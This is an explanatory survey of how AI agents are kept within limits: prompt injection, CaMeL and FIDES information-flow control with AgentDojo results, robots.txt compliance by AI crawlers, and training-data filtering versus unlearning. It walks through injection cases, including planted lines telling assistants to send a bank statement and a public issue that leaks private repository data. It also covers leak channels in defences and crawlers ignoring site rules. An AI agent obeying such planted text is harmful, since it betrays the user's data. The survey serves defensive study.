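Jing also ran 94 of the attacks against the real sandbox, on a relocated copy of the system. Of the 66 that gave a usable result, five took effect, or 7.6%. The close match with 7.7% is a coincidence, since the model had predicted 3.0% for those 66 attacks. Across all 94, it had predicted that five would take effect, but none of those were among the five that did. Three of the attacks that took effect deleted files inside the project folder, where the sandbox allows changes. The clearest failure deleted a file on another drive, because the sandbox blocked writing everywhere outside the project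 but blocked deletion only on the project's own drive.

The best evidence that the sandbox helped comes from a further test on the real system. Jing ran the attacks with the sandbox on and off and obtained 88 valid pairs. In 45 of them (51.1%), the attack ran without the sandbox and failed with it, and the reverse never happened. During the first attempt without the sandbox, two attacks reached the live system through a network path and deleted a protected file, which Jing then restored.

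Jing also compared the system with prompts. Jing told three models to require approval before any dangerous action, then had them judge 150 cases five times each. Going by each model's majority verdict, they let through between 89.8% (Claude Opus 5) and 100% (GPT-6 Astra) of the sample's 59 disguised attacks. These rates overstate how often the models agreed to an attack, because Jing counted a request for approval as permission, assuming that an unattended agent would approve its own request. Jing counted requests the same way for the four-component system but tested it on a different sample, so its 7.7% is only roughly comparable with the models' rates.

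Jing designed both the defence and the attacks and tested them on one machine. The percentages could be quite different with another policy or operating system, or against attackers who had studied the defence. Each layer's share of the blocked attacks also depends on the order of the layers, since the sandbox might have stopped some of the attacks that the text gate caught first.

The six refused tasks were legitimate work. The gate permitted files in the project folder and a temporary area, but the sandbox allowed writing only in the session's working folder, so an action could pass the gate and then fail in the sandbox. An operator could open the temporary area in the sandbox, which would let attacks write there too. Alternatively, the operator could remove that area from the gate's list, so that the agent would find out sooner that it had to work elsewhere.

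## Can an agent that reads untrusted text be kept within its limits?

Permissions limit what an agent can do, but not whose instructions it follows. An agent that answers a user's email must be able to read and send messages. If one message contains an instruction to forward the user's tax return to a stranger, and the agent follows it, every permission check passes because the agent has been granted all the access it uses.

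A program that misuses its own authority on someone else's behalf is called a confused deputy, a term from a 1988 article by Norm Hardy. His example was a compiler with permission to write to a system directory, which held both the compiler's usage statistics and the billing records. A user who had no access to the billing records named their file as the destination for the compiler's debugging output, and the compiler overwrote the records.

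Prompt injection can turn an agent into a confused deputy, a program tricked into misusing its authority, and an attacker only has to put text where the agent will read it. The model receives the user's request and the attacker's text as a single input, and nothing in it reliably marks which parts come from the user. Red Hat's *Beyond guardrails* (2026) compares this with SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a web form. Developers fixed that problem by sending the command and the form's contents to the database separately. Ordinary language models don't separate instructions from data in this way, although researchers are trying to train them to.

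### Private data, untrusted text and a way out

*Securing MCP-based Agent Workflows* (Ntousakis, 2026) describes, call by call, an attack on users of the GitHub MCP server that the NSA's guidance also mentions. The user asks an agent to fetch and address the issues in a public repository. Anyone can post an issue there, and an attacker has posted one asking for a new section about the repository's author, based on all the author's repositories. The agent lists those repositories, reads a private one, and publishes personal details from it in the public one.

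The theft needed private data, untrusted text and a channel to the outside, a combination known as the "lethal trifecta". Besides email, a public comment or a request to a web address can carry data out. An agent with no outward channel can still do damage, for example by deleting files on an attacker's instruction. Red Hat therefore describes a broader rule, under which no agent should combine untrusted input, access to sensitive systems, and the ability to change anything or send data out.

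An operator can enforce that rule by withholding tools. But many useful jobs, such as answering email, require all three, so the operator needs a finer control for them.

### Filters that look for hostile text

The most common defence is a filter, usually a second model that looks for malicious instructions in what the agent reads. Red Hat points out that a fast filter needs a less capable model, while one as capable as the main model makes every request slower and more expensive.

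A harder problem is that the same sentence can be an attack or a useful instruction. Agents have to follow some instructions they find while working, such as those in a tool's documentation. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) explains that whether an instruction is legitimate depends on who wrote it and how far it departs from the user's request. The paper also reports that defences that try to recognise malicious instructions often fail against attackers who adapt to them.

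Trained restraint also fails sometimes. *Bounded Agents* (2026) cites a test by the security company Gray Swan in which all 13 frontier models followed some planted instructions. Across 272,000 attacks, success rates ranged from 0.5% to 8.5% depending on the model. Filters and training reduce the number of successful attacks, but neither limits what a successful attack can do.

### How CaMeL runs a request

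Information-flow control limits an agent by tracking where data came from and where it may go, without judging its content. In *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (2023), Willison proposed splitting an assistant into two models, one with tools and one that reads untrusted text. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) describes CaMeL, a Google DeepMind system that adds a program and labels to this split.

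Suppose a user writes, "Email Bob a summary of Monday's meeting notes. His address is in the notes." Someone with access to the notes has added a line telling AI assistants to send the user's bank statement to an outside address. In simplified form, CaMeL's program might be:

```
notes   = find_file("Monday meeting notes")
address = reader("Find Bob's email address", notes)
summary = reader("Summarise these notes", notes)
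send_email(to=address, body=summary)
```

1. The planning model writes the whole program from the user's request and the tool descriptions. It has not read the notes, so the hostile line cannot add a call to the program.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the first line. It labels the notes with their source and with the people who may read them.
3. The interpreter passes the notes to the reader, a second model without tools. The hostile line may fool the reader, but can only change the text it returns.
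4. The interpreter gives the address and the summary the same labels as the notes, because both came from them.
5. Before sending the email, the interpreter checks a policy. Suppose the policy requires the recipient's address to come from the user or the user's contacts. This one came from the notes, so the interpreter blocks the call or asks the user.

The bank statement is safe because no line of the program opens it. If the user had typed Bob's address in the request, the system would have sent the email without asking first.

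The attacker can still influence what Bob receives. The reader might return a false summary. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the summary is empty. A stricter policy could require the body of the email to be trusted too, but then the agent could not send any summary of these notes. The attacker could also replace Bob's address and hope that the user approves it without looking. If the program contains a conditional step, such as adding a calendar entry when the notes mention a deadline, the attacker can decide whether that step runs.

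CaMeL also depends on someone writing the right policies. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) notes that an enforced policy may still not capture what the user meant. CaMeL checks each call separately as it happens, so it has no natural way to express a requirement about the whole run, such as that every booking must eventually get a confirmation. *CaMeLoT* (2026) proposes an extension for such rules.

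### How labels combine, and where they can leak

Labels follow simple arithmetic. Let *R*(*v*) be the set of people who may read a value *v*. If the agent computes *v* from *v*₁ to *v*ₙ, then

*R*(*v*) = *R*(*v*₁) ∩ … ∩ *R*(*v*ₙ)

and *v* is untrusted if any of its sources is. The agent may send *v* to a set of recipients *S* without asking only if *S* ⊆ *R*(*v*).

This also prevents leaks when there is no attacker. In an example from Microsoft's *Information-flow control*, Alex asks an agent to handle unanswered emails from Priya and Marco. Priya's email contains early sales figures that Marco is not allowed to see. The permitted readers of a reply based on both emails are {Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}, so the agent cannot send it to Marco on its own.

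Information that a program reveals by what it doesn't do is harder to track. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) shows that CaMeL misses some of it. Suppose a program sets a variable called `rich` to true, then changes it to false if a secret bank balance is low. If the balance is high, the interpreter skips the change and never labels the variable as secret, although its value now reveals that the balance is high. The ordinary Python loop that reruns a program after a failure can also leak information. Each refusal can reveal one bit about a secret, and repeated runs can reveal all of it. These leaks should be harder to exploit than an ordinary injection, because an outsider would need the planner to have written a suitable program.

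Garby and colleagues built a small programming language that closes such gaps and used a proof checker to verify its guarantees. The guarantees hold only if the developer labels the sources correctly and puts checks on the sensitive tools.

### FIDES and tasks that depend on what the text says

CaMeL's planner has to write code to handle a tool's output before seeing any of it. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) reports that developers therefore had to add descriptions of the output format to AgentDojo's tools. A larger problem is that the next step sometimes depends on the text itself, as when a user asks an agent to read new emails and do whatever they require.

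Microsoft's FIDES, which Costa and colleagues introduced, lets the planner choose one step at a time. When a tool returns untrusted text, the harness stores it and shows the planner only a variable name, which the planner can pass to another tool without reading the text. If the planner needs information from the text, it can query a model that has no tools and restrict the answer to, say, yes or no.

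Suppose the user wants a calendar entry if any of the last three emails proposes a meeting. The planner sees only a yes or no. If the answer is yes, the tool-less model extracts the details into a second variable, which the planner passes to the calendar tool without reading it. An attacker could get a false meeting into the calendar, but could hardly fit a new instruction to the planner into a yes or no. The planner can also read a variable in full, but its context then counts as untrusted and the policies block consequential calls from then on.

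### Results on AgentDojo

Researchers have tested both systems on AgentDojo, the benchmark Shi and colleagues used to test Progent. *AgentDojo* (2024) describes 97 ordinary tasks and 629 security test cases. In Costa and colleagues' tests with GPT-4o, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent and 21 against FIDES without its policies. With the policies on, Costa and colleagues counted no successful attacks. AgentDojo's checker counted three, which they discounted after inspection. They did not count actions that the policy allowed, or attacks that changed only text.

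The policies reduced the share of ordinary tasks that the agents completed:

| Setting | Ordinary agent | Ordinary agent with policies | FIDES with policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Messaging | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

Hiding untrusted text helped in three settings because the planner's context stayed trusted longer. In travel, many tools could run in an untrusted context anyway, and GPT-4o often handled the variables badly. With OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks.

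The figure of zero depends on how the data was labeled. Costa and colleagues marked a data field as untrusted if at least one AgentDojo attack used it. The result therefore shows that the mechanism works when the labels are right. An operator who doesn't know where attacks will come from might label the data less accurately.

Garby and colleagues say the original CaMeL paper reported two successful injections. In one, the user had asked the agent to make a payment following the instructions in a file, which the attacker had changed. In the other, the agent quoted hotel reviews word for word, which the benchmark's text matching counted as a successful injection.

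Later reruns found that CaMeL provided strong security but left most ordinary tasks unfinished. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports that none of the 629 attacks succeeded against CaMeL, but that it completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks. In the same comparison, Progent completed 59 and let at least 20 attacks through. Garby and colleagues reran the banking tasks with two models. CaMeL's policies blocked every attack in the runs that finished, and each model completed 18 of 48 ordinary runs, about half as many as without the policies. Both groups compared CaMeL with their own systems, and the SecureClaw team had to adapt CaMeL's code, so these figures may understate what a carefully configured CaMeL can do.

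A low rate of successful attacks can also overstate how much the labels contribute. In 97 of the 144 pairings of a banking task with an attack, the attack needed a tool that the program for the user's task would never call. Separating the planner from the untrusted text is usually enough to stop those attacks, so only the other 47 pairings tested the labels.

The case of the altered payment file seems to mark a real limit. Garby and colleagues' own agent failed in only two of 1,296 attacked runs, both of this kind. The agent has a command, "endorse", for treating untrusted data as trusted. Without that command the attack failed, but so did legitimate tasks that required acting on a file. If the user has told the agent to follow the instructions in a file, the agent cannot use the file's origin to tell a genuine bill from a false one.

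A model-based defence can also stop every attack in a test without offering the same assurance. In one of AgentDojo's own defences, a model chooses the necessary tools before the task begins. *The Same Zero* (2026) reports no successful attacks against it in 576 banking runs with a DeepSeek model, though the agent completed only 25.0% of its tasks. Costa and colleagues tested the same type of defence with GPT-4o and recorded ten successful attacks on the banking tasks.

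The AgentDojo paper describes its attacks as relatively simple, which matters more for defences that depend on the attack's wording than for those that check labels. The benchmark's tasks may also be too predictable. *AgentDyn* (2026) tested five defences on tasks whose steps are harder to predict. Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist injection, completed about 80% of tasks on AgentDojo but 53.4% on AgentDyn, and the share of successful attacks rose from 1.9% to 9.0%.

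### Deployment in 2026

Information-flow control has reached products, but mostly as an experiment. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) announced in May that FIDES was available as an experimental feature of Agent Framework, the company's toolkit for building agents. In its example, a public issue contains an instruction to read a file of secrets and post the contents as a comment. The agent may read the file, but doing so makes its context private. The comment tool accepts only public data, so the harness blocks the call or asks the user.

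In this release, an unlabelled tool counts as trusted and public. This is the opposite of Saltzer and Schroeder's fail-safe defaults, because a forgotten label lets data through instead of blocking it. Microsoft acknowledges the problem and has asked developers whether the default should be stricter.

GitHub's command-line coding agent, Copilot CLI, also has experimental support, but only for selected tools from GitHub's own MCP server. That server labels everything in a private repository as trusted, which would be wrong if someone had pasted in an outside email. Microsoft also suggests deriving policies from MCP tool annotations, for example by always allowing tools marked as read-only and closed to the outside world. This would save work, but the check would depend on the server's annotations being accurate.

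Ntousakis proposes a coarser scheme that labels whole tools as high or low in confidentiality and enforces the labels at a gateway between agents and MCP servers. The scheme needs no changes to the planner, but someone still has to label every tool by hand, and a tool that reads both public and private repositories fits neither label.

Labels also spread, which engineers call label creep. In Microsoft's release, once an untrusted issue enters the context, the rest of the run counts as untrusted unless the developer removes the text. Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, simulated label creep without language models, measuring the share of tool calls that introduced a sensitive label or ran under one. Dividing the work among more agents slowed the spread but added connections to monitor. If every agent can contact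 every other, going from 5 agents to 20 raises the number of connections from 10 to 190. Even the best layout did not prevent the spread, so Gregory and colleagues conclude that systems also need safe ways to remove labels.

An agent with memory can save hostile text while handling one request and act on it in a later one. *SPA* (2026) therefore keeps the labels attached to stored data and plans each new request without showing the planner that data's contents.

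### Browser agents

An agent that operates a browser or desktop is harder to protect because its actions have no fixed meaning. A policy can refer to the recipient of an email, but a click at a given point on the screen might open a menu or delete an account. The agent also normally has to look at the screen before each step, and *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (2026) points out that the screen mixes trusted and untrusted content. Trusting everything on the screen is unsafe, but the agent is useless if it trusts none of it.

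Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, kept CaMeL's separation by having the planner write out every situation it could foresee before the agent looked at anything. The plans averaged about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with 5 and 4 for AgentDojo. The system kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models on OSWorld, a set of realistic computer tasks. An attacker could not add new actions, but could steer the agent into the wrong branch by misleading the model that reads the screen.

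*Secure-CUA* (2026) describes an agent that plans one step at a time, committing to a short program before it reads the untrusted content for that step. It completed 53.55% of 400 web tasks, compared with 55.12% for an undefended agent and 13.17% for a CaMeL-style one. If other groups confirm this, most of the CaMeL-style agent's shortfall came from planning everything in advance rather than from separating planning from untrusted content. But these runs contained no attacks, and the security guarantee comes from a proof about an idealised version of the system.

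Other designs hide the untrusted parts of a page. In *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use*, the user lists trusted websites and email contacts once, and the agent's planner sees the screen with everything else masked. *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (2026) applies the mask to the page's underlying structure, so the agent can keep working step by step.

The same paper describes the protections that Google has designed for agents in Chrome. A separate model, isolated from web content, vets each action, and the browser restricts the agent to data from sites relevant to the task. The vetting relies on a model's judgement, which can be wrong, while the restriction on sites is enforced. But that restriction does not help when the hostile text is in a review or comment on the site that the user wants the agent to visit.

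Christodorescu and colleagues describe another approach, ceLLMate, which checks the requests that the browser sends to a website instead of the clicks that cause them. A request to post a comment has a recognisable form whichever button produced it, so a policy can permit that request and refuse the others. ceLLMate needs information from the site's developers about what each request does.

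## Do AI crawlers obey robots.txt, and can websites keep them out?

Most of the limits described so far are ones people place on agents they run themselves. A website's owner has less control, because the programs that visit the site run on other people's computers. The owner can publish rules and rely on visitors to follow them, or set up the server to block visitors it recognises.

Websites usually publish their rules for crawlers, which are programs that fetch web pages automatically, in a file called robots.txt. Crawlers often work by following links from one page to the next. The robots.txt format dates from 1994, when they were becoming common.

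### How a crawler reads the file

A robots.txt file can be as short as this:

```
User-agent: GPTBot
Disallow: /
Allow: /press/
```

GPTBot is the crawler that OpenAI uses to collect training data. The owner of this site wants it to fetch the press releases and nothing else. A compliant crawler works through the file as follows:

1. Before fetching any page, it requests robots.txt from the top level of the site.
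2. It looks for its own name in the `User-agent` lines. If its name isn't there, it follows the rules for `*`, which means any other crawler. This file has no such rules, so every crawler except GPTBot may fetch everything.
3. It compares each address with the rules under its name and applies the longest one that matches. The address `/press/june` matches both rules, but `/press/` is longer than `/`, so GPTBot may fetch the page. The address `/archive/1998` matches only the ban.
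4. It skips the forbidden pages, and it fetches robots.txt again from time to time in case the owner has changed it.

All four steps happen in the crawler's own software. The web server doesn't check the file when a request arrives, so it would send GPTBot the archive page if GPTBot requested it. The 2022 standard, *RFC 9309*, describes the rules as ones that crawlers "are requested to honor" and states that they "are not a form of access authorization". This doesn't settle whether a breach has legal consequences.

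### Three kinds of AI visitor

AI companies send programs to websites for three main purposes, and OpenAI has a separate name for each:

| Kind | Why it visits | OpenAI's version |
|---|---|---|
| Training crawler | To collect material for training models | GPTBot |
| AI search crawler | To index pages so that a chatbot can find them later | OAI-SearchBot |
| User-triggered fetcher | To load a page that may help answer a user's question | ChatGPT-User |

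Separate names let a site owner block one kind of crawler and admit another, but many crawlers serve several purposes. In *コンテンツ独立記念日から1年*, a post on the blog of the network company Cloudflare, Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear (2026) attribute 52% of crawler requests in June 2026 to training and more than 36% to mixed-purpose crawlers. If an owner bans Googlebot to keep pages out of AI training, the site may also lose its place in Google's search results.

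Website owners can ask Google and Apple not to train AI models on their pages by banning the names Google-Extended and Applebot-Extended in robots.txt. No actual crawler uses these names, so the companies still fetch the pages for their search indexes. Owners have to trust the companies to honor the request, because a website's logs can't show what happens to pages after they are fetched.

### Do the crawlers comply?

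*Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives* (Kim, Bock and colleagues, 2025) studied the logs of 36 websites at Duke University, which recorded 130 self-declared bots over 40 days. The study also tested four versions of robots.txt on one busy site, each for two weeks. The first restricted almost nothing, and the second added a request to wait 30 seconds between pages. The third allowed bots into only one section and the fourth banned them from every page, but both exempted eight bots, mostly from search engines.

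The table shows the share of requests that complied or, for the delay, the share of gaps between requests that did. SEO crawlers collect data for companies that help websites rank higher in search results. Headless browsers, which scrapers often use, run without a visible window.

| Kind of bot | 30-second delay | One section only | Complete ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI assistants | 91.0% | 13.1% | 100% |
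| AI training crawlers | 56.0% | 35.2% | 77.1% |
| AI search crawlers | 89.5% | 67.3% | 34.8% |
| SEO crawlers | 64.5% | 83.2% | 63.9% |
| Headless browsers | 3.6% | 27.8% | 1.1% |
| Average, including other kinds | 61.8% | 31.4% | 26.1% |

On average, compliance fell as the rules became stricter, but AI assistants and training crawlers complied best with the complete ban. The only assistant in the detailed results was ChatGPT-User. Compliance also varied widely between companies. GPTBot, Anthropic's ClaudeBot and Amazon's Amazonbot all scored 100% under the ban, compared with 20.2% for PerplexityBot, 4.3% for Apple's Applebot and 2.8% for ByteDance's Bytespider.

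The three columns are not strictly comparable. A bot that rarely visits will leave 30 seconds between pages even if it never reads robots.txt. Under the ban, bots were allowed to request only robots.txt, so a bot could raise its score by fetching that file repeatedly. Ordinary search engines averaged 18.6% under the ban, although none of the five listed individually scored below 36%, so other bots must have pulled the average down. If these included the exempt bots, part of the overall decline reflects visits that the site allowed.

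Kim and colleagues also report that AI search crawlers rarely check robots.txt. On three other sites, fewer than 40% of AI search crawlers and fewer than 40% of AI assistants fetched the file at least once in every week-long period. A new ban may therefore take a long time to have any effect. Even though they rarely check the file, AI search crawlers had an average compliance of 64.4% across the three sets of rules.

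In *Somesite I Used To Crawl* (2025), Liu, Luo and colleagues found better compliance among the large AI companies. They built two small websites, one whose robots.txt banned all crawlers and one whose robots.txt banned AI crawlers by name. Nine AI crawlers visited unprompted over six months, and seven complied, including GPTBot, ClaudeBot and OAI-SearchBot. Bytespider read the file and ignored it. ChatGPT-User visited once without reading it.

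Applebot complied in this study but scored 4.3% at Duke. The Duke site kept changing its rules, so a crawler working from an old copy of the file could have appeared to break the current ones, but this probably doesn't explain two full weeks of forbidden requests unless Applebot checked the file very rarely. Two small new websites may also attract less crawling than a busy university site, giving a crawler fewer chances to break a rule.

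Liu and colleagues also asked AI assistants to open pages on the test sites. The built-in fetchers of ChatGPT and Meta's assistant read robots.txt and stayed out. The researchers then tested 23 outside services that fetch pages for apps in ChatGPT's app store. Twenty never read robots.txt, and only one read it and complied. A site that bans ChatGPT-User can therefore still receive visits from ChatGPT apps, through services the owner has probably never heard of.

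### Who writes the rules

Robots.txt can keep out a compliant crawler only if the website has a rule that covers it. Liu and colleagues surveyed 203 artists who share their work online, and 59% had never heard of robots.txt. After reading an explanation, three quarters of those artists said they were likely to use it, although 77% doubted that AI companies would respect it.

Many artists cannot edit their site's robots.txt. More than 78% of the 1,182 artists' websites that the researchers examined used one of eight hosting services, and only the paid version of Wix let customers edit the file freely. None of the artists using that version had done so. Squarespace offered a simple switch for refusing AI crawlers, but only 17% of the artists using Squarespace had turned it on.

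The Squarespace switch is another request that looks like an access control. It only adds the names of ten AI bots to robots.txt, so a crawler that ignores the file can still scan the site. But the company told customers that with the switch on, "your site won't be scanned to train AI models".

Large sites use robots.txt more. According to Zyte's *Four in 10 sites block AI bots with robots.txt*, from September 2026, nearly four in ten of the world's top sites are closed to AI crawlers that obey the file. Zyte sells scraping tools, so its customers have an interest in how many sites these rules affect.

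### Fetchers sent by a user's question

The most recent compliance figures come from TollBit's *State of the AI Bots* (2025), which reports that 13.26% of AI bot requests in the second quarter of 2025 went to pages that robots.txt disallowed, up from 3.3% earlier. TollBit sells publishers tools for blocking and charging bots, so it benefits from concern about scraping.

TollBit's *State of the Bots* (2026) covers bots that bypassed robots.txt in the first half of 2026. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Says Robots.txt May Not Apply To ChatGPT's Fetch Bot* (2026) gives the report's main results for Europe. About 15% of identified AI page fetchers reached addresses that the sites had disallowed. ChatGPT-User, Bytespider and Youbot each did so on nearly half of the European sites that had named them. These figures can't be compared with those for 2025 to show a trend, because the 2025 figures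 covered all AI bots.

Digiday's *European publishers are getting hit harder by AI bot scraping, report finds* (2026) reports that the sample covers 3,906 publishers, 456 of them European. Bots ignored the rules of the median European site nearly three times as often as those of the median North American site. TollBit's co-founder Olivia Joslin suggests that this is because AI companies want text in more languages. Grzegorz Piechota, a researcher at the news-media association INMA, notes that the mix of publishers among TollBit's customers could also explain the difference.

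A bot can break robots.txt rules only on sites that set them. Only 9% of the European sites disallowed Anthropic's fetcher, Claude-User, so a low count of breaches for a bot like this is weak evidence of how it would behave if more sites banned it.

TollBit counts any request to a disallowed address as a bypass, whatever the bot's operator has promised. This matters because several operators no longer promise compliance. On 9 December 2025, OpenAI removed the language about complying with robots.txt from its description of ChatGPT-User, PPC Land (2026) reports. Google added Google-Agent to its list of user-triggered fetchers in March 2026. The operators' current positions, as PPC Land and Search Engine Journal describe them, are:

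| Operator | Fetcher | Position on robots.txt |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | ChatGPT-User | The rules may not apply, because a user initiated the request |
| Perplexity | Perplexity-User | It generally ignores the file, for the same reason |
| Google | Google-Agent | Fetchers of this kind generally ignore the file |
| Anthropic | Claude-User | It respects the file |

OpenAI, Perplexity and Google are in effect arguing that a user's agent is not a crawler. Nobody expects a browser to check robots.txt before opening a page for someone. The standard's introduction uses search engines that follow links across the web as its example of a crawler, and gives the inconvenience of crawlers visiting an entire site as the reason for the rules. A program that loads one page for one person causes no more inconvenience than that person would. On this view, banning ChatGPT-User is like banning a particular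 browser.

The reply on behalf of publishers is that the person never visits the site. Maynard of Akamai, a network company that also sells protection against bots, told Digiday that "the risk isn't just that content is taken, it's that the visit never happens" (*New data shows publishers face growing AI bot, third-party scraper activity*, 2026). A publisher that relies on advertising or subscriptions pays to produce the page but earns nothing from it unless the reader follows a link. Few readers do, according to TollBit (2026), which reports that the click-through rate from AI platforms fell from 0.8% to 0.27% among publishers without licensing deals.

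An AI assistant that fetches a page for a user is most like a browser when the user supplied the address. Often the user only asks a question and the assistant chooses which pages to open, which is closer to what a search engine does. The site's loss of a visit is a weaker argument for applying robots.txt to these fetches than it seems, because readers with ad blockers also bring in no advertising revenue, and the file has never applied to readers. The two sides disagree about what the file is for. A single fetch does no harm if the file is meant to spare servers from excessive traffic, but if it is meant to let owners decide how others use their work, it matters little who started the request.

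A site can lose more than it gains by banning every AI bot. If it disallows both OAI-SearchBot and ChatGPT-User, it drops out of ChatGPT's search answers because OpenAI honours the ban on OAI-SearchBot, but ChatGPT-User may still fetch its pages.

### Blocking bots at the network

A website owner can enforce a ban on crawlers by having a server refuse their requests. Many sites do this through a reverse proxy, a server that receives requests before the website does and decides whether to pass them on. Cloudflare runs the best-known service of this kind. If all traffic has to go through the proxy, it can check every request, which is known as complete mediation, but the proxy still has to work out who is making each one.

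The simplest way to block AI crawlers is to check the name each visitor sends, but this only stops crawlers that give their real names. Liu and colleagues tested Cloudflare's "Block AI Bots" setting by sending requests to their own site under the names of known crawlers. At the time, the setting blocked 17 AI bots but let others through, including Applebot and OAI-SearchBot. The test didn't show whether Cloudflare would have caught a crawler that called itself Chrome.

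A crawler's network address is harder to fake than its name. Several operators publish the addresses their crawlers use, so a proxy can reject a supposed Googlebot that connects from elsewhere. Kim and colleagues looked for impostors by checking which networks each bot's requests came from. They found 33 suspicious requests out of 9,103 under Googlebot's name, and 381 out of 15,132 under the name of Baiduspider, the crawler for the Chinese search engine Baidu. So few suspicious requests can't explain most of the disobedience at Duke, although the university's own filters had probably already removed other impostors. At the time of Liu and colleagues' study, Anthropic published no addresses for ClaudeBot, so sites could not verify it this way.

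Signed requests make address lists unnecessary. The operator keeps a private key and publishes the matching public key. Its crawler signs each request with the private key, and the proxy checks the signature with the public key. Another program can copy the crawler's name but cannot produce a valid signature without the private key. If the signature also covers the site's address and an expiry time, an impostor cannot reuse it on another site or after it expires. As with the signed messages that the NSA recommends for MCP, the signature proves who sent the request but not what the sender will do with the page.

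None of these methods identifies a crawler that poses as an ordinary reader. To detect one, the proxy has to check behaviour, such as how fast the visitor requests pages, and small technical details that differ between a real browser and an imitation. These checks give probabilities, so they have the same weakness as the classifiers that screen a model's answers. James Rosewell, whose company 51Degrees sells bot protection, concedes in Press Gazette's *Amazon and Meta AI bots account for most website visits* (2026) that there is "no technical solution that can stop the bots entirely".

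Since July 2025, Cloudflare has blocked training crawlers on new domains unless the owner allows them. In July 2026 it announced that from 15 September, new domains would by default block both training crawlers and user-triggered fetchers on pages with advertisements, but still allow search crawlers. On those pages, the block would stop ChatGPT-User whether or not OpenAI chooses to follow robots.txt, as long as the fetcher identifies itself.

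Under the same announcement, a crawler that combines search with training must satisfy the rules for both. A customer who blocks training will also block Googlebot, Applebot and Bing's crawler unless they opt out. Cloudflare wants these companies to split their crawlers by purpose. Until they do, the proxy can't let a mixed-purpose crawler in for search alone.

Blocking also lets websites charge AI companies for access. TollBit's proxy, for example, can send bots that haven't paid to a payment page instead of the article. Cloudflare also charged AI companies for each crawl, but in July 2026 it began moving to payments that depend on whether an answer used the content. Both schemes depend on how well the blocking works, because AI companies have little reason to pay for pages their bots can get free. Larger publishers often negotiate with AI companies directly. Liu and colleagues found that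 484 popular sites lifted their restrictions on GPTBot between August 2023 and October 2024, many after their owners signed licensing deals with OpenAI.

### What blocking costs visitors and websites

Checks for disguised bots also affect people. CAPTCHAs, puzzles meant to be easy for humans and hard for machines, delay readers, and Kim and colleagues note that AI systems now solve many of them easily. Blocking a network address shuts out anyone else who uses it, which particularly affects people on VPNs (services that route many users' traffic through shared addresses). The bot's operator can usually switch to another address.

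Blocking also shuts out automated visitors that most site owners would have no reason to refuse. When Liu and colleagues measured how many popular sites block AI crawlers, 15% of the top 10,000 rejected their research software even though it used the name of an ordinary browser. Archives and accessibility tools that load pages automatically could be blocked too.

Websites that block AI crawlers can also lose readers. PPC Land cites research from Rutgers and Wharton in which news publishers lost about 7% of their weekly traffic within six weeks of disallowing AI crawlers in robots.txt. The decline appeared in data on human browsing, so the missing b​visits alone don't explain it. Publishers that block AI crawlers may differ from others in ways that also affect their traffic, but the result suggests that some readers had been finding these sites through the blocked services.

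## Can a model be denied a capability rather than told not to use it?

Website owners who block crawlers want to keep their pages out of other people's models. A model's developer may also leave pages out of the training data so that the model never learns something dangerous, such as how to make a biological weapon. The developer can instead train the model to decline dangerous requests, or offer it only through a service that blocks them. These three approaches are not equally effective if the developer publishes the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training.

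| Aim | Usual methods | What the restriction depends on | After the weights are public |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model lacks the ability | Filtering the training data, unlearning | Nobody supplying what is missing | It lasts until someone teaches the model or gives it the information |
| The model has the ability but declines to use it | Refusal training | The model's learned disposition | Further training can remove it |
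| The model has the ability but the service doesn't deliver it | Classifiers, identity checks, staged access | The provider's servers | It ends at once |

A missing ability resembles an enforced restriction in that the model can't get around it by ignoring an instruction. But nothing blocks the model from trying, so the restriction works only to the extent that the model doesn't know how to do the task.

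### Filtering the training data

Models learn from hundreds of millions of documents, so a filter has to be cheap to run. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, built one to remove text about biological threats:

1. A program searches each document for terms on a blocklist, which a language model compiled from 24,453 documents on the subject.
2. The program keeps any document with fewer than two of these terms. More than 90% of documents pass at this point.
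3. A small classifier reads the remaining documents and discards those it considers likely to contain the unwanted knowledge.

The classifier used less than 1% of the computing power that training required. The team applied it in only one version of the final training phase. In the much larger first phase, the team discarded every document with two or more blocked terms, which removed 8.42% of the total.

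The researchers then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, with and without the filters. They tested the models with questions on fairly harmless biology that stands in for dangerous knowledge. On the standard multiple-choice test, a model could score 46% by always picking the longest of the four answers. The researchers therefore removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and added a version in which the model never sees the options side by side. On that version, the filtered models did no better than chance.

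The team found no loss of unrelated abilities in tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading, though such tests could miss subtler effects of discarding so much text. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists high costs, filtering errors and damage to data quality as obstacles to filtering at scale.

### Why unlearning is easier to reverse

Unlearning is meant to remove knowledge from a model that already has it. O'Brien and colleagues compared their filters with circuit breaking, a leading method that trains the model to scramble its internal processing of dangerous text and leave other processing unchanged. The two approaches did about equally well when the researchers only asked the models questions. Ordinary tests therefore can't establish whether a model lacks knowledge or just doesn't show it.

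The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of text about the removed subject, over ten times as much as the post-training methods withstood. Even training on unrelated text from Wikipedia quickly stopped circuit breaking from working, while the filtered models remained ignorant of the subject. A company that adapts a model to its own documents could therefore undo unlearning by accident.

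A likely explanation, which O'Brien and colleagues take from earlier research, is that training a finished model rarely changes its underlying capabilities and instead adds a thin "wrapper" that hides them, which later training can remove. A model trained on filtered data has no hidden capability to uncover, so someone has to teach it the subject.

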